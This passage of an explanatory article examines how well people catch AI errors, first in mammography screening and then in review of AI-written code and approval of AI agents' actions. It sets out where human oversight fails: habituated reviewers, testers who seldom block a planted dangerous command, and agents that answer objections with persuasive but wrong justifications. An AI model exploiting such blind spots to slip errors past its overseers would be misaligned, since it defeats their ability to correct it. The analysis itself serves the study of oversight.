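It is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%. It falls to about 0.47 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and to 0.08 when *p* is 1% or 99%.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested the design on 41,469 old examinations from Utrecht, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. The AI's certainty was high enough in 38% of examinations that radiologists would have read only the other 62%. The design would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and both approaches recalled about 24 women per 1,000. The AI would have wrongly cleared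 one cancer that the original screening had found.

The two thresholds saved much more work than a risk score alone would have. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, radiologists would have had to read 91% of examinations if the researchers had ignored uncertainty and sent only the highest-scoring examinations to double reading. Letting the AI decide every case would have more than doubled recalls, to 52.8 per 1,000.

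The design also avoids making cancer rarer among the examinations radiologists read. Cancer was about as common in the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000, including some cancers radiologists would miss) as in the whole dataset, whereas PRAIM's radiologists had to read a large group of examinations with almost no cancer. The remaining examinations would be harder, though. Verboom says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on examinations the AI was uncertain about. These may take longer to read, so cutting examinations by 38% may not cut reading time by 38%.

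The main weakness is that nobody can catch the AI's errors when it is confident. Radiologists could easily review its confident recalls for false alarms, since the AI alone would have recalled 19% of the recalled women, or between four and five per 1,000 screened. Confident misses are harder to catch, because people would have to read many of the examinations that the design is meant to spare them. The Dutch results also come from one screening unit and old images. Verboom's team plans a study on current patients, and a service should wait for its results before letting AI decide any cases this way.

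*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026, that keeps the human reader and takes uncertainty into account. The software labels a positive or negative result as reliable, or directs radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and about 95% with the new system. Specificity did not differ significantly.

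These figures come from an early laboratory test and will not carry over directly to screening. The negative predictive value without AI was only 66.4%, so about a third of the cases called normal had cancer, which must have been very common in the test. The system could also make readers more likely to accept a miss when the AI is confident. The larger reader studies its developers call for should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

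### What the AI shows

**Location.** The AI's mark helps a reader only if it is in the right place. In the NHS accuracy study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of them but the exact spot in only 58%. Readers should therefore search both breasts again when the AI flags a woman, even if the marked area is clearly harmless. Nobody has tested whether this instruction works, and it would lengthen arbitration.

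**Confidence.** People don't always make good use of information about how sure the AI is. The pathologists who missed throat cancers often ignored warnings of low confidence. Kokje and colleagues discuss three earlier face-matching studies in which a similarity score did not reduce reliance on wrong advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty became more cautious, but they also more often rejected correctly filled medication that the AI had advised them to accept. In screening, the same reaction could mean more recalls of healthy women.

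Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that readers should treat an AI flag differently when a woman has been screened before. Among women attending for the first time, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first human reader flagged 11.8%, yet the AI flagged slightly more of the cancers. Among women who had attended before, the published rates imply that the AI flagged about 6.4% and the first reader 4.5%. Human readers could compare these women's mammograms with earlier ones, which the AI did not use.

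A service could place the earlier image beside every AI mark and ask arbitrators to be more cautious about dismissing flags on first screens. Both ideas are untested, and slow-growing cancers could still look unchanged between images.

### Testing the check in service

Airports test baggage screeners by projecting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener whether they noticed. A screening service could similarly plant old mammograms with known cancers that the AI had missed. Researchers have planted AI errors in laboratory studies, but none of the trials described earlier did so in a live worklist.

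For a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year, 43 planted AI misses would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within 15 percentage points. They would make up less than 1% of the reader's work and take under an hour to read. Most of the effort would go into preparing them. Each planted mammogram needs a believable date, machine type and earlier images, and the software must never send a result to a real woman.

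Planting cancer images would roughly double the number of cancers the reader sees. This might counteract the prevalence effect, but it could also make readers recall more healthy women, so a service should watch its recall rate when it starts planting them. If the same few images are reused, readers will recognise them and the catch rate will look too high. Telling readers the answers at the end of each session would let them learn within weeks what kinds of cancer the AI misses.

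Britain's PERFORMS scheme already tests breast screening readers on sets of difficult mammograms with known diagnoses and tells them privately how they compare with their colleagues. A service could add AI opinions to such a set, including some wrong ones. This would be easier than planting cases, but readers would know they were being tested, so the results would not show how they perform in routine work.

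Audits of cleared cases are already routine for cervical smears in the United States and in English eye screening. But someone who knows a case has been cleared may be inclined to agree. A service could avoid this by returning the sampled cases to the ordinary worklist as if they were new.

Regular reading without AI might preserve skill, but no study has shown that it does. If a service like MASAI's read 10% of its examinations without AI, the saving in readings would fall from 44% to about 40%. At MASAI's detection rates, readers would also find about 14 fewer cancers per 10,000 examinations read without AI than with it. Showing readers the AI's result after they have recorded their own opinion gives them practice without withholding the AI's help from any woman.

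### Noticing changes in the AI or the images

Kelly and colleagues found that software can perform well on old images and still need adjustment when a service starts to use it. They first tested Google's AI on mammograms, mostly taken in 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five British services. They followed the women for 39 months and compared the AI with the original first reader. The AI would pass if its sensitivity and specificity were no more than five percentage points below that reader's.

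The AI passed on both sensitivity (54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader) and specificity (94.3%, compared with 95.2%). Among 1,000 women, it flagged about two more with cancer than the first reader did, and eight or nine more without. When the researchers simulated replacing the second reader with the AI, the two readings together flagged 17.7% more cancers than before. But that figure counts cancers flagged before arbitration, and Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators discarded most of the additional ones.

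The researchers then ran the AI silently at 12 London screening sites in two services between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set its threshold on images from about 2016. After two weeks, they checked the number of women flagged against their target of staying within two percentage points of the first reader, and raised the threshold.

| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
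|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts equally well on the old and new images, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on both. But the scores it gave to the images had changed, so the same threshold flagged more women. Newer mammography machines were probably one cause. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The second service still missed the target with the new threshold, so one correction may not be enough.

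The share of women flagged is a useful early warning because it is available within days. In a service that screens 500 women a week, a typical rate of 6.5% would vary by about two points in either direction by chance. A jump to 11% would stand out in the first week, but a rise to 7.5% would take more than a month to detect. Breaking the figure down by machine makes the cause easier to find but leaves fewer women in each group.

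This figure barely changes when the AI misses more cancers. If the AI's misses doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 per 1,000 women, its flags would fall only from 65 to 64.2 per 1,000. If flags rise because of a group of women with more disease, a service that raises the threshold to bring flags back to normal could also discard real cancers. The service should therefore check how the new threshold would have classified its recently confirmed cancers.

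*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls for monitoring after an AI system enters use. A sensible minimum would be a silent run of a few weeks before launch and again after any change of software or equipment. Kelly and colleagues have shown that a silent run is feasible with current patients. The service should also retest its readers after any such change, because the readers may have learned to expect the old system's errors.

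### Who answers for a decision

Fear of being sued could change how readers respond to AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in one of two invented cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a cancer in the chest. The participants received different information about the AI, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains. The table gives the share who sided against the radiologist, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

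| What the jurors were told | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct AI finding than for missing the same abnormality without AI. When the AI had missed it too, they were no harsher than when no AI was used. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives readers a reason to accept the AI's flags but no additional reason to look for abnormalities it misses.

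Accepting more flags would reduce mistaken overruling, but it could also mean recalling many more women. In GEMINI, reviewers would have recalled 1,345 women instead of 55 if they had recalled every woman the AI had flagged. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient, though less so in the cancer case. In screening, about 99 in 100 flags that people had not already acted on led to no cancer diagnosis, so this information might help a radiologist even more, but nobody has tested that.

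Recording a first judgement before seeing the AI's opinion may protect the reader in court, as well as help the service measure how well the check works. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read a brain scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

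These participants read short descriptions and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the percentages don't predict real verdicts. But the pattern may extend beyond American juries. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American and German members of the public and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a drug dose. All three groups thought accepting the AI's advice was more reasonable than rejecting it when the advice matched standard care, but saw little difference between the two when it didn't. The case concerned treatment, so it is only indirect evidence about reading images.

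Brady and colleagues note that responsibility can extend beyond the reader to the developer and to the institution that introduced the AI. Before starting, a service should agree in writing who may overrule the AI, who sets its threshold and who can switch it off. For each case, it should record the reader's first opinion, the AI's output, the software version and, if someone overruled the AI, the reason.

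### Figures to track

| Figure | First useful | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women the AI flags, by machine and software version | Within weeks | A sudden change suggests that the images or the software have changed |
| Share of examinations the AI cannot read | Within weeks | A rise may point to an equipment fault and means more work for human readers |
| Share of AI-only flags that arbitrators recall | After a few months | A steady fall may mean that arbitrators are dismissing flags out of habit |
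| First opinions that readers change after seeing the AI's | After a few months | Many changes from suspicious to normal suggest that readers are giving up correct suspicions |
| Catch rate for planted AI misses, at first reading and after arbitration | After a year for each reader | A fall at first reading suggests weaker searching, while a wider gap after arbitration suggests that arbitrators are siding with the AI |
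| Disease found when people re-read cleared cases | After several audits | A rise suggests that the AI or the readers are missing more |
| Interval cancers that the AI or a reader had flagged | After two or three years | A rise suggests that arbitrators are discarding correct findings |

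## What the evidence implies for overseeing more capable AI

Screening services have studied many thousands of cases to measure how often people correct AI errors. Users of more general AI also depend on human checks. Programmers review AI-written code, and people approve the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, browsing websites or sending messages. Whether the screening results apply to these checks depends on what makes a human check work.

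Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People can take over when the AI fails, correct its individual errors, or combine with it so well that together they outperform either alone. To correct an individual error, a person needs to:

- be able to judge the case without the AI's help;
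- make mistakes on different cases from the AI;
- keep looking even though errors are rare;
- have the authority and time to act.

### Judging a case without help

Screening readers can catch many of the AI's errors but not all. In the NHS automation-bias experiment, readers working alone found most of the cancers that the AI had missed. But many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so more careful reading would not find them.

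A programmer can usually judge a short change to familiar code. Reviewing code is much harder if the AI has rewritten thousands of lines, or if the user cannot program. People who supervise agents may also see only one step at a time. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, but a single command may mean little to someone who doesn't know which files it affects. The difference in rejection rates does not prove that people are better at finding errors in plans, because most commands are harmless and some users who reject a plan have changed their minds.

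People can also contribute information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give this as a reason why full automation may not be best even when the AI is accurate. Arbitrators in London had earlier mammograms that the AI had not analysed, and someone using an agent knows what the task is for. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). This kind of oversight should stay useful even if the AI becomes a much better programmer than the user, but it won't help with a security flaw that the user can't recognise.

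### Making different mistakes

Radiologists and AI tend to miss some of the same cancers, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Software checks can also share an AI's errors, but for a different reason. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift in which people rely less on their own checks and more on evidence the agent produces, such as passing tests and screenshots. If an AI misunderstands the task and writes both the code and the tests, the code may pass because the tests contain the same misunderstanding.

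A reviewer who looks only at those test results has no independent opinion. To form one, the reviewer could write down what the program should do in a few difficult cases before seeing the AI's code or tests. This resembles recording a judgement on a mammogram before seeing the AI's result. We can't infer from the screening studies how many more software faults this would reveal, but the reviewer would at least form an understanding of the task independently of the AI.

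### Continuing to look when errors are rare

Several studies from 2026 show how people's behaviour changes as they gain experience with AI or work through a long session.

| Behaviour | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reject the AI's finding of a blood clot in the lung | 30% | 12% by the second year |
| Reviewers approve code written by AI | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Users let Claude Code run without approving any action | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% |
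| Users interrupt Claude Code | 5% of turns | About 9% |
| Paid testers block a planted dangerous command | About 17% | About 5% after 50 or more prompts |

The radiology figures come from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI. The mammography experiments lack this kind of long-term record. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists learned the AI's findings were usually right, or that they stopped checking them carefully.

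The code-review figures raise the same problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to publicly available software. It compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest. As approvals rose, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

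Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust, partly because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also attract fewer comments. Approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against the AI having improved, though experience and date are hard to separate over only seven months. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help settle the question, but the study did not measure code quality.

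*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up study, suggests that reviewers' written comments are a poor way for managers to judge their effort. It found that half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, and that reviewers differed widely in what they commented on.

Anthropic interprets its own figures more favourably. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, which Anthropic suggests may be because they have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

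Only the last row of the table measures a catch rate, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. They were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

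### Missing the error or being too ready to approve

In 2024, Markus Langer and colleagues proposed using signal detection theory to study human oversight, with the AI's errors as the signal that people must detect. An overseer may be unable to tell errors from correct output (low *d′*) or too reluctant to object (high *c*). Training or better information might help overseers recognize errors, while reluctance to object may call for a change in incentives or in how often people have to decide.

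The Anthropic figures imply a *d′* of roughly 0.8 and a *c* of roughly 1.5 for the testers, if they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users reject permission requests (3%). The Norwegian radiologists had a *d′* of about 2.8 and a *c* between 0.2 and 0.4. On that assumption, the testers were much worse at recognising a problem and much more reluctant to object. The comparison is loose, because the 3% comes from different people and includes refusals that had nothing to do with danger.

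The fall from 17% to 5% during a session could also have either cause. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later, they would have become readier to approve commands but no worse at recognising danger. If they still refused 3% later, their *d′* would have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands at each stage, so it is unclear which happened. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people.

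### Having the authority and time to act

Someone may notice an error and still fail to correct it. In London, first readers flagged most of the cancers that the AI had missed at the original screen, but arbitrators then cleared most of those women. Gaube and colleagues stress that to intervene, people must know when to act and have the power to do so. Otherwise, the organisation makes them responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

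With agents, the timing of a human check matters as much as the checker's formal authority. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a document and restore the old version, but cannot recall an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Anthropic's own AI classified the actions, and the company could not see every safeguard its customers used.

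If only irreversible actions needed approval, a user who now gets 100 requests might get about one. They would have more time to judge it, and serious errors should be more common among the requests they see, which would counteract the prevalence effect. But this depends on identifying irreversible actions correctly. If software wrongly classifies one as harmless, no person reviews it before it happens, just as nobody checks a mammogram that the AI has cleared on its own.

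### When the AI sees what people cannot

Checking an AI's work is hardest when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

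People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better (−0.54).

One research team used the same design for different tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
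|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need the AI's help are also the least able to check its answers.

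These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, the update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. Its results were similar. People and AI together did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

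How much a reviewer must achieve depends on the AI's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of the AI's decisions that are right, *h* the share of its errors that people correct, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that people wrongly overrule. Let *L* be the harm from an uncorrected error and *K* the harm from a wrong overruling. The check does more good than harm if

*h* / *f* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (*K* / *L*)

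If both mistakes are equally harmful and the AI is right 73% of the time, people must correct its errors at 2.7 times the rate at which they overrule its correct decisions to break even. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they must do so at 99 times the rate. Upgrading the AI can therefore make a helpful human check harmful, as in the earlier worked example.

A weak check can still be worthwhile if it prevents something disastrous. Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands about 4.5 times as often as users reject ordinary requests. If one command in 10,000 were dangerous, the check would be worthwhile only if allowing that command were at least 2,200 times as harmful as refusing a harmless one. Deleting a company's only copy of its data might be that harmful, but misplacing a file probably isn't. This calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the other 9,999 requests.

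Screening offers an example of people holding back a better detector. Arbitrators in London lowered sensitivity to about the level of two human readers. But they also removed most of the AI's false alarms, and many of the flags they overruled in women with cancer had marked the wrong place, so some of their overruling was sound judgement. As AI improves, raising fewer false alarms and placing its marks more accurately, reviewers will have fewer good reasons to overrule it.

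*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also defends combining people with AI, arguing that the value lies more in helping people judge how reliable a decision is than in relative accuracy. Recording where readers and AI disagree does help a service decide which cases to investigate, but the human doesn't have to make the final decision for the service to get this benefit.

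It may be better to check an AI's finding with a different kind of evidence than to ask a person whether they can see what the AI detected. When researchers offered magnetic resonance imaging to women with high AI scores, no radiologist had to agree that the mammogram looked suspicious. Similarly, a programmer can run code that they would struggle to follow, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language even if nobody understands why the proof works.

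These checks still leave work for people. Code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in a situation that nobody tested. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person must decide whether the statement expresses the question they meant to ask. That judgment is often much easier than checking the whole proof, so it is a better use of a reviewer who is weaker than the AI, provided that someone can state the goal precisely. Many tasks, such as advising on business strategy, have no equivalent of a software test or proof checker.

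Another option is to give people and AI separate parts of the work. In an editorial described by RSNA (2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not show the division caused the improvement. Dividing the work can raise average performance, but it can also leave nobody to correct errors in the AI's share, as in screening programmes that let AI clear mammograms alone.

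### How far the screening results carry over

Screening has several advantages that other uses of AI often lack.

| | Screening | AI-written code | Agents acting for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Usually whether someone needs further tests | Whether the code is correct, secure and what the user wanted | Whether to allow or stop an action |
| When errors come to light | Within weeks for false alarms, often years for misses | Within minutes if a test covers the fault, otherwise perhaps never | Sometimes at once, sometimes only after harm |
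| Who checks | Trained readers who see thousands of cases a year | Anyone from an expert to someone who cannot program | Often an ordinary user |

Even in medicine, the correct answer is not always certain. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses myeloma, a blood cancer whose diagnosis depends partly on whether at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow are of a particular type. Experts disagree about borderline cells, sometimes enough to change the diagnosis. A catch rate measured against their majority opinion therefore partly reflects how often a reader agrees with other readers. A breast cancer does usually lead to a biopsy eventually, but nobody may ever find out whether an AI's advice on a complicated decision was good.

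Screening software also doesn't adapt to the person checking it. It gives a mammogram the same score whoever is reading, and developers can train it on confirmed diagnoses. But developers train many general AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and if raters overlook a certain kind of error, training can reward answers that contain it. An agent can also respond to an objection with a new justification, which may be more persuasive without being more correct. A catch rate measured on errors that don't adapt to the reader may therefore overstate how often people would catch these systems' errors.

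Disappointing results from screening therefore carry over more easily than encouraging ones. If trained readers with a narrow question often miss the AI's errors, an untrained user with a vague question probably won't do better by inspection alone. Success at removing false alarms from mammograms is weak evidence that the same person could judge an unfamiliar piece of code. But software is easier to oversee in some ways, because programmers can run a test thousands of times, undo many changes, and learn that they were wrong without waiting three years for the next screening round.

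### Article 14 and the case against relying on oversight rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, including those used in screening, so that people can effectively oversee them. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements cover much of what a human check needs, but they don't address whether the person's errors are independent of the AI's.

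Article 14 requires a form of double reading for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Because these reviewers see only the matches, they can correct false ones but cannot find people whom the system failed to recognise. Graders who see only the eye photographs that AI has flagged have the same limitation.

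Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that medical devices belong to this second group. A coding agent would usually fall outside Article 14 unless someone used it for one of the listed high-risk purposes.

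The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14 but may narrow where it applies. The text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including human oversight, where other product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Products of a type already on the market before the rules start generally don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly. Screening software changes often (Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM), so whether existing products must meet the rules may depend on which updates count as significant.

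Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it anyway, Green argued, makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post about AI agents, applies this argument to the person who clicks "approve" and then takes the blame. Mock jurors judged radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct AI finding, which gives that concern some support.

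The evidence from screening partly answers this objection, because trained people do correct many AI errors when they can see the case and have time to judge it. The Act also has safeguards besides Article 14, including requirements for risk management and adequate accuracy. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight need not depend on one person checking each output. Others can watch for changes in the system's overall performance. The researchers in London did this when they noticed that Google's AI was flagging too many women, and they raised its threshold.

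None of this fully answers Green, because an organisation could satisfy a rule like Article 14 without measuring how many errors its overseers correct. Green would instead require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Britain's screening committee has taken a similar approach to automated eye grading by inviting comments on its evidence review and withholding a recommendation in the meantime.
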